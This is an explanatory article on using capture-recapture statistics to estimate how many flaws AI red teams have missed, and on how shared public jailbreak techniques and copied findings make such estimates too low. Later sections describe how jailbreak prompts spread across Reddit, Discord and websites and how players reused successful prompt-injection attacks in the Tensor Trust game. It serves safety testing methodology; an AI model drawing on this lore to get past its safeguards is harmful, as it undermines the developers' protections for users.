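# How shared tools, public jailbreak techniques and overlapping staff distort estimates of the flaws AI red teams have missed

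## Red teams, duplicate findings and the estimate of what remains

A red team is a group of people who try to make an AI system fail so that its developer can find and fix the flaws. The term comes from military exercises in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", and computer security later adopted it for groups that imitate attackers. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people who red-team a language model, the kind of AI system that answers written requests in a chatbot, receive instructions on what the model is not supposed to do. They then prompt it repeatedly, using different strategies to draw out the unwanted behaviour.

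Beyond that, practice varies. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, object that the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", leaves open who should do the testing, with what resources, and what they should look for. In the six exercises they examined, some developers used handpicked experts in fields such as law or national security, while others used crowds of paid online workers or visitors to a public event. Some had language models attack themselves. This section is about human teams.

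As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a model has a flaw but cannot guarantee that it has none. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how many flaws remain. If two red teams test the same model, the developer can use the number of flaws that both found to estimate how many neither found. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently, but human testers may read the same forums, run the same tools and even work for both teams.

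### Findings and duplicates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards should block. Safeguards can be brittle, and CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recalls that users have bypassed them just by phrasing a forbidden request kindly. Some writers blur "jailbreaking" with "red teaming", and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) uses "red teaming" for the whole family of such methods. Counting flaws, though, requires distinguishing each flaw from the jailbreaks that exploit it, because one flaw may allow hundreds of differently worded jailbreaks. Feffer and colleagues mention an exercise that yielded a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, but that figure is a count of attempts and gives little indication of the number of separate flaws.

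A finding is one distinct flaw that a red team has demonstrated and reported. The organisers of the 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention, similarly asked for major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks.

No natural boundary separates one flaw from the next, so counting them requires a rule. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Under this rule, two prompts that the same fix would stop belong to one finding, however different their wording.

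A duplicate is a finding that more than one team reported. If two members of the same team find the same flaw, it is a repeated entry on that team's list, not a duplicate. The overlap between two teams is the number of findings that both reported.

### The two-list estimate

Biologists have long used this kind of overlap to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives the example of someone who bands 41 frogs at a pond, returns a week later, catches 62 and finds bands on 6 of them, which puts the population at roughly 420.

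For red teams, let N be the unknown total number of flaws in the model. The first team reports n₁ findings, the second reports n₂, and m of them are duplicates. The first team has found a share n₁/N of all the flaws. If the second team's search has nothing to do with the first team's, its findings should contain flaws from the first list in about that same proportion, so m/n₂ should be close to n₁/N. Rearranging gives the two-list estimate:

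N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014), a blog post by the data scientist Eugene Bobukh, derives the same formula for software bugs. In its invented example, a company's engineers find 40 bugs in a year, outside researchers find 20, and 4 bugs appear on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 20 ÷ 4 = 200 bugs in all.

The post mistakenly gives the total as 100. It divides the 4 shared bugs by the 20 that the outsiders found and treats the result, 20%, as the share of known bugs that the outsiders can detect. But they found 4 of the 40 known bugs, or 10%. If they detect 10% of all bugs and found 20, the total is 200. The two groups together found 40 + 20 − 4 = 56 different bugs, which leaves an estimated 144 unfound, compared with 44 under the post's total.

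With so few duplicates the answer is fragile. Three shared bugs instead of four would have given 267, and five would have given 160. With none at all the formula asks for a division by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working methods for people who use AI tools, ran into exactly this when it applied the estimate to defects that reviewers had found and the overlap was zero. In small samples the plain formula also tends to come out too high. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version in 1951 that behaves better:

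N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the Microsoft numbers this gives 41 × 21 ÷ 5 − 1, or about 171 bugs, of which 115 have not been found. For Geer's pond it gives 377 frogs.

Chapman's version also gives a margin of error. In *Hepatitis A surveillance*, Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues (2018) used this version to estimate how many people in Catalonia had caught hepatitis A over five years, from one list of cases reported by physicians and another by laboratories. The lists held 547 and 216 cases, with 105 in common, and the estimate was 1,121, with a 95% interval from 985 to 1,258. The same interval formula, applied to the 40, 20 and 4 of the Microsoft example, gives a range of about 58 to 284, with the lower end barely above the 56 bugs already known. This interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the assumptions behind the estimate are wrong.

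### What the estimate assumes

Carmona and colleagues list four conditions: the population does not change during the count, the person counting can tell when two records refer to the same case, every case has the same chance of appearing on a list, and the lists are independent. Each condition also applies to red teams, with complications.

The set of flaws stays fixed only if both teams test the same model in the same state, but developers revise their models and safeguards, sometimes during testing. The second part of Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* describes this problem in ordinary software. Once the company fixes a bug that one group reported, the other group can't find it, and new code brings new bugs. The post suggests restricting the comparison to code that both versions share. Anyone comparing two red-team reports can at least check whether they name the same model version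 and safeguards.

Whether two findings count as the same flaw depends on the rule for telling flaws apart. If someone rereads the two lists in the Microsoft example and decides that two more pairs of entries describe the same bug, the overlap rises from 4 to 6 and the plain estimate falls from 200 to 133. Software engineers can often settle such cases by checking which code change removed the bug. With a language model the evidence is usually less clear, because one round of retraining may alter the response to many kinds of prompt at once.

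Equal chances of being found is plainly false for most systems, because some flaws are easy to hit and others take skill or luck. This does no harm if the flaws that one team finds easy are no easier than the rest for the other team. The difficulty comes when the same flaws are easy for both. The hepatitis figures show the pattern. By the study's own estimates, physicians' reports caught about 77% of cases in children under 15 and about 26% in older patients, and laboratory reports caught 25% and 12%. Children were thus likelier to be on either list. Separate estimates for the two age groups come to 393 and 959, which add up to 1,352, some 230 more than the estimate from the pooled lists. (A regression that adjusted for age and several other characteristics gave 1,120, but with an interval stretching up to 1,525.)

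Two teams' searches are independent if one team's finding a flaw makes the other team neither more nor less likely to find it. Two lists alone cannot test this. Carmona and colleagues tried to do so by calculating an odds ratio, which multiplies the number of cases on both lists by the number on neither, then divides by the product of the number only on the first list and the number only on the second. Under independence the ratio equals 1. They got 0.99 and took this as confirmation. But they had estimated the number of cases on neither list, 463, with Chapman's formula, which assumes independence, so the ratio was almost certain to be close to 1. Judging whether two searches were independent requires knowing how the searchers worked.

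Another limit is that the method can count only unknown bugs of a known kind, according to the Microsoft post. Before anyone had thought of a certain class of attack on websites, nobody could have estimated how many sites were open to it. For a language model, N is at best the number of flaws that people could eventually find with present methods, and techniques not yet invented may expose others.

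### Estimates for language models

A search of the research literature and the wider web in December 2026 found no published two-list estimate of a language model's flaws. In 2015, Geer wrote that he knew of nobody who had used the technique to estimate undiscovered security holes in ordinary software. He proposed commissioning three or more independent penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) against the same target.

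The closest published work on AI estimates other quantities. Li and colleagues consider a developer who runs a system on tasks drawn from its expected use and records each failure and whether it is of a new kind. Their procedure puts an upper limit on the probability that the next output will show a new kind of failure. The developer can check this limit as often as desired and stop when it is low enough. In a test on about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote code for real users, the procedure needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the probability had dropped below 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies methods from the same statistical tradition to the conditions that a machine-learning system may meet in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how likely the worst prompts are to succeed as the number of prompts grows.

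None of this needs two teams, so it doesn't depend on the teams being independent. However, the method of Li and colleagues requires tests whose relation to real use is known, and a red team's prompts don't meet that requirement because testers concentrate on areas where they suspect flaws. The probability of a new failure can also be low while many rare failures remain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for how much damage a failure does, and finding rare, damaging failures is a large part of a red team's purpose. It therefore remains tempting to use the overlap between two reports as evidence about the remaining flaws.

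### Why many duplicates can mislead

When two teams test a model and the second report largely repeats the first, there seems to be little left to find. The two-list estimate puts a number on what remains. If one team reports 40 flaws, the other reports 20, and 16 appear in both reports, the plain estimate is 40 × 20 ÷ 16 = 50 flaws in total. The teams have found 44 different flaws, so 6 should remain.

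Now suppose the model really has 200 flaws, and public techniques can expose 50 of them. Both teams use only those techniques, and they search independently among the 50 flaws. The first team finds 40 of them, or 80%, and the second finds 20. The expected number of duplicates is 80% of 20, which is again 16.

| | Model with 50 flaws | Model with 200 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws within reach of both teams' techniques | 50 | 50 |
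| First team's findings | 40 | 40 |
| Second team's findings | 20 | 20 |
| Duplicates | 16 | 16 |
| Two-list estimate | 50 | 50 |
| Flaws actually unseen | 6 | 156 |

In both cases the formula correctly recovers the size of the area the teams searched, but that area covers the whole model only in the smaller one. The numbers 40, 20 and 16 don't distinguish the two models, and a more careful formula for small samples would not help, because the missing information is where each team got its ideas.

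Real teams rarely confine themselves as neatly as those in the invented case, but testers do bunch together. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way of red teaming, compared its results with earlier exercises at DEF CON and at the AI company Anthropic. Testers in those exercises had fairly open instructions, yet their attacks clustered in areas that the organisers had not named as main targets, notably malicious use and narrow failures such as the release of personal information. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. They warn that areas that take more work to attack may go completely untested. Two teams short of time could therefore agree on most of their findings and leave the same areas untested.

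## How shared search makes the estimate too low

In the invented case above, both teams could find only the same 50 flaws. Real teams usually do a little better, finding many of the flaws that circulate publicly and, at a lower rate, some of their own. The estimate is still too low, by an amount that depends on how closely the two teams' chances of finding a flaw are correlated across flaws.

### The covariance formula

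Suppose the first team finds flaw i with probability p₁ᵢ and the second finds it with probability p₂ᵢ. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the averages of these probabilities over all N flaws. On average, the first team then reports N × p̄₁ flaws and the second reports N × p̄₂. If the teams do not communicate, both find flaw i with probability p₁ᵢ × p₂ᵢ, and the expected number of duplicates is the sum of these products over all N flaws.

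The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a term called the covariance, written C here. C is positive if the flaws that the first team is unusually likely to find tend to be ones that the second team is also unusually likely to find. It is negative if the tendency runs the other way, and zero if there is no tendency. The expected number of duplicates is therefore

m = N × (p̄₁p̄₂ + C)

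and putting the expected counts into n₁ × n₂ ÷ m gives

two-list estimate ≈ N ÷ (1 + C ÷ (p̄₁p̄₂))

The result is approximate because real counts scatter around their expected values. If the covariance C is zero, the estimate is about right, even if some flaws are much harder to find than others. If C equals p̄₁p̄₂, the product of the teams' success rates, the teams share twice as many findings as chance would produce, and the estimate is about half the true number. Because C is divided by this product, a given covariance distorts the estimate more when each team finds only a small share of the flaws.

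The formula has no term for where the teams got their ideas, so flaws that are easy for anyone to find affect the estimate in the same way as flaws publicised on a forum.

Engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s with safety-critical systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams in the hope that a mistake in one version will not recur in the others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of a hypothetical population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Programs by two programmers who never communicate fail independently on any particular input, but the chance that both fail on a randomly drawn input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so we should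 expect separately written programs to fail together more often than independence predicts.

Assuming independence can greatly underestimate how often programs fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If their failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. The same review describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for independence to be believable.

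Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative because one team may find easy what the other finds hard. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to the search for faults in a single program, which is much closer to red teaming. They gave each fault a chance of escaping each search method. Two methods used together miss more faults than they would if they missed faults independently if and only if the covariance of those chances is positive. A team's chance of missing a fault is one minus its chance of finding it, so this covariance equals the C in the formula above.

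Data in the 2000 paper also show how much a shared method can matter. Experimenters planted eight faults in a simulated railway-signalling program. Computer science students then looked for them, 27 by inspecting the code and 36 by running tests, and the paper gives the share of each group that missed each fault. Suppose two of these students were two red teams. The covariance formula, applied to the published shares, gives an estimate of 6.7 faults for two inspectors, 6.6 for two testers, and 7.9 for one inspector and one tester, against a true total of eight.

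The two inspectors had the same training and used the same method, so they tended to miss the same faults. This can explain the shortfall even if neither copied the other. If the faults had been hard for everyone, the estimate from the mixed pair should have been low too. But eight faults are too few to be sure, and on a second program the covariance between inspectors and testers was negative, which would make the estimate too high.

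### A model with 200 flaws

To see the size of the error, suppose a model has 200 flaws, 50 of which can be found using public lore, meaning the jailbreak techniques and prompts shared on forums, chat servers and social media and in repositories and papers. Two teams each find 80% of those 50 flaws and 10% of the other 150, so each reports 40 + 15 = 55 findings.

On average, the two teams' lists share 32 of the 50 flaws in public lore (80% × 80% × 50) and 1.5 of the other 150 (10% × 10% × 150), for an expected overlap of 33.5. Each team finds 55 flaws, so the two-list estimate is 55 × 55 ÷ 33.5, or about 90 flaws.

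The covariance formula gives the same answer. Each team's average chance of finding a flaw is 55 ÷ 200 = 0.275, so p̄₁p̄₂ is 0.0756. The average chance that both find a flaw is 33.5 ÷ 200 = 0.1675. C is the difference, 0.0919, which is 1.215 times p̄₁p̄₂. The estimate is therefore 200 ÷ (1 + 1.215), or about 90.

Between them the teams have found 55 + 55 − 33.5 = 76.5 different flaws. The estimate implies that about 14 remain, when the true number is 123.5. Chapman's small-sample version gives almost the same estimate, with a 95% interval from about 78 to 101. The interval is narrow because there are many duplicates, and its upper end is far below the true total of 200.

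If the two teams had searched independently with the same success rates, they would have found about 95 different flaws between them, and only about 15 of those would have been found by both. Because both teams relied on the shared lore, they found fewer different flaws, and the large overlap in their findings makes it look as though fewer flaws remain than actually do.

The estimate is too low only if both teams rely on public jailbreak techniques. Suppose the second team had instead found 27.5% of the flaws of each kind. It would still have reported 55 findings, but the expected overlap would have been about 15 and the estimate 200, even though the first team took most of its ideas from forums.

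### The odds ratio as the factor of understatement

The 200 flaws fall into four groups:

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 33.5 | 21.5 |
| First team missed it | 21.5 | 123.5 |

The odds ratio, written θ from here on, is (33.5 × 123.5) ÷ (21.5 × 21.5), or about 9. The true number of unseen flaws, 123.5, is also about 9 times the 14 that the estimate implies.

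The two factors are always exactly equal. Let a be the number of flaws that only the first team found, b the number that only the second found, and u the number that neither found. The first list then has m + a entries and the second has m + b, and the two-list estimate is

(m + a)(m + b) ÷ m = m + a + b + (a × b ÷ m)

The first three terms on the right add up to the flaws already found. The last term, a × b ÷ m, is thus the estimate's figure for the unseen ones. By definition θ = (m × u) ÷ (a × b), which rearranges to

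u = θ × (a × b ÷ m)

The true number of unseen flaws is the estimated number multiplied by θ. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses a general form of this relation to turn limits on the dependence between lists into limits on population size.

The rule also explains the earlier case in which the teams could reach only 50 of the 200 flaws. Both teams found 16 flaws, the first team alone found 24, the second team alone found 4, and neither found the other 156. That makes θ 26, and multiplying the estimated 6 missed flaws by 26 gives the actual 156.

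θ multiplies only the unseen part, so the error in the total is smaller. In the worked example the total is too low by a factor of about 2.2, not 9. For a developer deciding whether to keep testing, though, the unseen part is the figure that matters.

The error grows as the teams find fewer flaws through their own work. In the table below, each team always finds 80% of the 50 publicly known flaws, and only the share it finds of the other 150 varies.

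| Chance of finding a flaw outside public lore | Findings per team | Duplicates | Two-list estimate | Seemingly unseen | Actually unseen | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 56 | 179 | 35 | 56 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 70 | 38 | 129 | 27 | 98 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 55 | 33.5 | 90 | 14 | 123.5 | 9 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 32.4 | 70 | 7 | 137 | 19 |
| 0% | 40 | 32 | 50 | 2 | 152 | 76 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of unseen flaws rises from 56 to 152, while the estimate of that number falls from 35 to 2. A developer who judged testing by how low the estimate was would prefer the teams in the bottom row, who only repeated what was already public.

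### Common sources and direct copying

So far the two teams have drawn on the same source but have not been in contact. Findings can also pass directly from one team to the other, for instance if a tester on the second team has read the first team's report. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders*, a study of overlapping lists of victims, uses the term "list dependence" only when being on one list directly affects a person's chance of being on another. Differences between people that make some more likely to appear on every list are a separate cause of positive dependence.

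When a common source guides both teams, each team still makes its own discoveries. Two testers might read the same forum post, try the technique separately, and both find that it works on the model. For any given flaw, the second tester's chance of success is the same whether or not the first succeeded. The two teams' results are dependent because the post raised both testers' chances on the same flaws, and C measures all of this dependence.

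Copying lowers the estimate in a different way, by adding duplicates that the second team didn't find on its own. Suppose a system has 200 flaws, all equally easy to find. Two teams search independently and each finds 40, including 8 that both found. The estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 8 = 200, which is correct. The second team then reads the first team's report, reproduces 12 findings it had missed, and adds them to its own list. It now has 52 findings, 20 of them duplicates, and the estimate drops to 40 × 52 ÷ 20 = 104.

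The teams knew of 72 different flaws before the copying and know of the same 72 after it. The number of unseen flaws is still 128, but the estimate now puts it at 32, and θ has gone from 1 to 4. C is zero throughout, because no flaw was easier to find than any other. To cover copying, the formula needs a second term, D, which is the average amount by which the chance that both teams report a flaw exceeds p₁ᵢ × p₂ᵢ:

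two-list estimate ≈ N ÷ (1 + (C + D) ÷ (p̄₁p̄₂))

The overlap reflects only the sum of C and D, so two reports with many duplicates look the same whether the teams read the same forum or one team read the other's work. If someone traces how the findings arose and removes the 12 copied ones from the second team's list, the counts return to 40, 40 and 8 and the estimate is right again. When the duplicates come from a common source, there are no entries to remove, because both teams did find the flaws.

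Disease registers provide real cases of both kinds. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden* covers norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England. Its lists were expected to be positively dependent because the same environmental health officers may notify several bodies, so an outbreak that one of these officers knows about is likely to appear on more than one list.

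*The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* (Stock, Maly and colleagues, 2015) compared cases confirmed by a national laboratory with cases that regional epidemiologists had entered in a separate database. In 2011 the laboratory began sending the epidemiologists quarterly reminders to report missing cases. A case reported because of a reminder is already in the laboratory's records, so it increases the overlap between the two sources without adding a new case.

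Between 2010 and 2013 the laboratory's list grew from 306 cases to 375, and the epidemiologists' list from 133 to 384. The published totals imply that the number of shared cases rose from 96 to 335. The estimated share of all cases captured by the two lists together rose from 81% to 99%, leaving only about 6 cases missing in 2013. Stock and colleagues assume that the lists were positively dependent, especially after the reminders began, and treat their percentages as upper limits. If θ was 4 in 2013, about 23 cases were missing. The capture rate would still be 95% because these lists were nearly complete, which red teams cannot assume about their own.

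### Why two lists cannot reveal the dependence

One multiplication would correct the estimate if θ were known, but θ cannot be calculated from two reports, however long they are. Two lists divide the flaws into four groups, and the reports give the sizes of only three, m, a and b. Calculating θ also requires the fourth, u, which is the number being estimated.

Suppose two teams each report 55 flaws and 34 of these appear in both reports, leaving 21 unique to each team. If the teams' findings are independent, the number of unseen flaws, u, is 21 × 21 ÷ 34, or about 13. If the odds ratio θ is 3, u is about 39, and if θ is 9, u is about 117. Any other value of u also fits the same two reports, because θ can always be set to (34 × u) ÷ (21 × 21), so the reports give no evidence for one value over another.

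Testing for longer does not solve this problem. A full description of the situation needs four quantities (the number of flaws, the two teams' success rates, and θ), but two teams supply only three counts, whether they test for a day or a year. More testing reduces the random scatter in those counts, which narrows the interval around the estimate, but it does not supply the fourth piece of information needed to estimate all four quantities.

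Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every estimate of this kind rests on an assumption about how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Models that fit the lists equally well can therefore give arbitrarily different totals. They conclude that nobody should produce an estimate from a set of lists unless an assumption can be justified from knowledge of how those lists came about. This standard is stricter than the one many users of the method apply, but it follows from the counting argument.

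Attempts to test for independence with only two lists tend to be circular. The Catalan hepatitis study, for example, filled the fourth cell with its own estimate. The Czech study's odds ratios, between 0.98 and 1.06 for the four years, appear to be circular in the same way. The published totals for 2010 and 2013 reproduce those years' ratios when the fourth cell is filled with the estimated numbers of missing cases, 80 and 6.

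Stock and colleagues also ran a check that used information beyond the three counts. They divided the patients into five age groups and tested whether both lists covered the same groups poorly. The correlations were 0.90 in 2012 and 0.88 in 2013, both statistically significant, but the evidence is weak because there were only five groups. This comparison can reveal dependence that comes from the patients' ages, but it can't rule out dependence within an age group. For example, it would miss dependence caused by reminders that worked equally well for all ages.

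### What a third list adds

*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing whether two data sources are independent requires a third. A third red team adds information because three lists divide the flaws into eight groups, according to which teams found them. The reports can count seven of these groups, all but the flaws that every team missed.

Each flaw the third team found was also found by both of the other teams, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. All four counts are known, so analysts can calculate the odds ratio between the first two teams for these flaws. The unknown count is the number of flaws that all three teams missed. To estimate it, analysts usually assume that the odds ratio between the first two teams is the same among the flaws the third team missed as among those it found.

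The statistical tool for this is a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. With three lists there is a baseline, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists, and a term for all three together. That makes eight terms and only seven counts. The three pairwise terms can be estimated, but only after someone has fixed the three-way term, normally at zero. The missing count is then

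u = (found by all three × found by the first only × found by the second only × found by the third only) ÷ (first and second only × first and third only × second and third only)

In the 200-flaw example, suppose a third team behaves just like the other two. On average, all three teams find 25.75 flaws, each pair finds 7.75 that the remaining team misses, each team alone finds 13.75, and no team finds the other 109.75. The formula estimates about 144 unseen flaws, for a total of 234. This is much nearer to 200 than the two-list estimate of 90, but it is too high instead of too low. The formula assumes that the odds ratio between two of the teams is the same among the flaws the third team found as among those it missed, but here the ratios are 5.9 and 4.5. The assumption would have held exactly if the third team had been equally likely to find every flaw.

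Copying between teams can make the estimate too low. Suppose the first two teams search independently, and the third finds 20% of the flaws by itself and picks up 30% of each of the other teams' findings. The three-list formula then estimates only about 63 unseen flaws for every 100 that exist. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, found the same weakness in medical and social registers. When one service refers people directly to another, the assumption that the highest-order interaction term is zero often fails, and the estimates can be seriously biased. They call such people "precaptured" because their second appearance is not a genuine recapture.

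The method can sometimes correct for referrals. In simulations of disease surveillance, *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* found that, of the methods it compared, only a log-linear model fully corrected for them. But in the most complex scenario, which combined referrals with differences between patients and between places, the model's estimate was too low even with all the pairwise terms included.

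A third team helps least when it knows nothing that the others don't. Suppose all three teams find 80% of the 50 flaws in public lore, independently of one another, and none of the other 150. The odds ratio between any two teams within the third's list would be exactly 1, so the teams would appear to have searched independently, as they did among the 50 flaws within their reach. The formula would give a total of 50, because none of the seven counts includes any of the other 150 flaws.

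Adding more lists does not remove the assumption, and makes it harder to judge. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two main ways to supply the missing information. One is to measure enough about each case that the lists can be treated as independent among similar cases. The other is to collect several lists and set the highest-order interaction term to zero. With four lists, the second approach requires certain ratios of odds ratios to be equal, and it is hard to see what knowledge of the searchers could justify that.

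Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show how much the estimate can depend on this choice. They reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo in 1999, three compiled from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, which together recorded 4,400 deaths. Setting the four-way term to zero gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths. Assuming instead that two of the interview projects, run by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent gave 9,691. The second figure is the two-list estimate, calculated by multiplying the 1,528 deaths on one list by the 685 on the other and dividing by the 108 on both.

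They prefer the lower figure. The two projects covered similar areas, and neither made an overt effort to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to other researchers. They add that Human Rights Watch chose interview locations partly based on earlier reports of abuses, which could have made the lists positively dependent and the figure too low. These arguments concern how the interviewers worked, which the counts do not record.

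## Tracing findings to forums and public prompt collections

Counts of red-team findings don't record each finding's provenance, meaning where the idea behind it came from. Many ideas start as a prompt in a public post. Other people copy and vary the prompt, someone adds it to a website or code repository, researchers put it into a dataset, and professional testers may pick it up at any of these stages. Two teams that have never been in contact can therefore report the same flaw, and each may truthfully name a different source.

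### From a first post to public collections

The most detailed record of the early stages covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They drew on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chat spaces), three websites and two open datasets. They counted 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 posted only one, while 28 kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

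Many of the 1,405 prompts were versions of one another. Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character changes would turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 clusters. They call these clusters of similar texts "communities". About nine in ten were small, and a typical small cluster appeared on two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. On average, the larger ones appeared on seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that people pass on prompts that work and drop those that don't. If so, any prompts that two red teams both borrow most likely come from a few long-lived clusters.

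The clusters generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large cluster grew from a role-play prompt that first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023, on one Reddit forum. Variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Another cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. People on Discord had asked others not to post these prompts in public, to avoid detection. For over three months, testers on that Discord server could use a technique that testers who read only Reddit or the websites could not see.

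The usual order changed during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the large clusters appeared only on a single website. The 23-day lag therefore applies only to one short period. The dates also show only when a prompt first appeared in one of the 14 sources, which may be well after someone wrote it.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reconstructed the histories of 76 prompts on one of the same websites, where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, from 188 archived copies of the site's data from February to December 2023. Their dataset dates each prompt from the day it had the most net votes, roughly when it went viral, and leaves out earlier votes. Anyone who used these dates to check whether a technique was public before a red team's test would sometimes date it too late. Piet, Chow and colleagues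 also rechecked prompts that Shen and colleagues' dataset labelled as jailbreaks, and kept only about a third. Most of the rest were stories written to draw out one kind of explicit content, or other texts that nobody could reuse for a different request.

The same work gives some idea of how fast public jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues trained a program to detect jailbreaks using only the first month's examples. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so most of the later prompts still resembled the early ones. This suggests that two teams testing months apart may share much of their material. However, Piet and colleagues had no record of which jailbreaks people actually used each day. They generated most of their examples by sampling prompts at random, weighted by the website's votes. About half the draws favoured prompts with high accumulated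 vote totals, so older popular prompts kept appearing in the data whether or not anyone still used them.

Research collections also overlap. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gathered 448 jailbreak prompts, including many versions of the best-known ones. Six of the places they searched (two websites, two Reddit forums and two Discord servers) are also among Shen and colleagues' 14 sources. Piet and colleagues took nearly all their jailbreaks from one of those two websites and from Shen and colleagues' dataset. Two red teams that start from different ones of these collections will cite different papers but test many of the same prompts.

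### Copied attacks among the successes

Forum archives show where a prompt appeared but rarely who copied it from whom. The online game Tensor Trust recorded more. Each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and tried to break into other accounts by submitting text meant to make the model ignore its instructions. Players could read every attack on their own account and reuse it on others. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the game's complete log of 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024.

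When an attack had beaten a player's defence, that player used the same text against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The figure was 0.72% for attacks that had failed and 0.03% for comparable texts that were circulating in the game but had never reached the player. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within a day.

Chen and colleagues then worked backwards from about 300,000 attacks to see whether the attacker had met the text before first using it.

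| History of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it earlier, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Attacker was the first recorded user | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Three-quarters of the attacks used a text that the attacker was the first to submit, but these produced fewer than half of the successes. Red teams' reports list successes, so if testers behave like these players, a team can spend most of its time on its own ideas and still deliver a list in which about half the entries had already been used by someone else. A team's account of how it spent its time therefore doesn't reliably show where its findings came from.

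The percentages themselves don't apply to red teams. The players competed for virtual money against models from 2023, and the table counts attacks, so a text that worked 50 times is counted 50 times, while a red team would report it once.

Tracing can be hard even with a complete log. In 13.8% of the successes (third row), somebody else had used the text first, but the attacker had never received it or anything similar in the game. The attacker may have found it on a forum, heard about it from a friend or come up with the same words independently.

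### How professional testers pick up public techniques

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, students and an artist, and some worked on professional red teams. The team asked them to demonstrate an attack on screen where possible, sorted the transcripts into themes without a hypothesis to test, and stopped recruiting when new interviews added little.

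Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed took inspiration from each other's prompts, and the researchers made "a team effort" part of their definition of red teaming, even for people who belonged to no formal team. One interviewee, who had written a blog post about jailbreaks, stressed that most of the examples in it were other people's. Another described perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who adopted each other's ideas or developed them in group chats. Interviewees also exchanged ideas on Reddit and in Discord and Slack channels, one of them open only to professionals, and one person mentioned TikTok. Because ideas spread through so many channels, failing to find a technique on one forum is weak evidence that it wasn't public.

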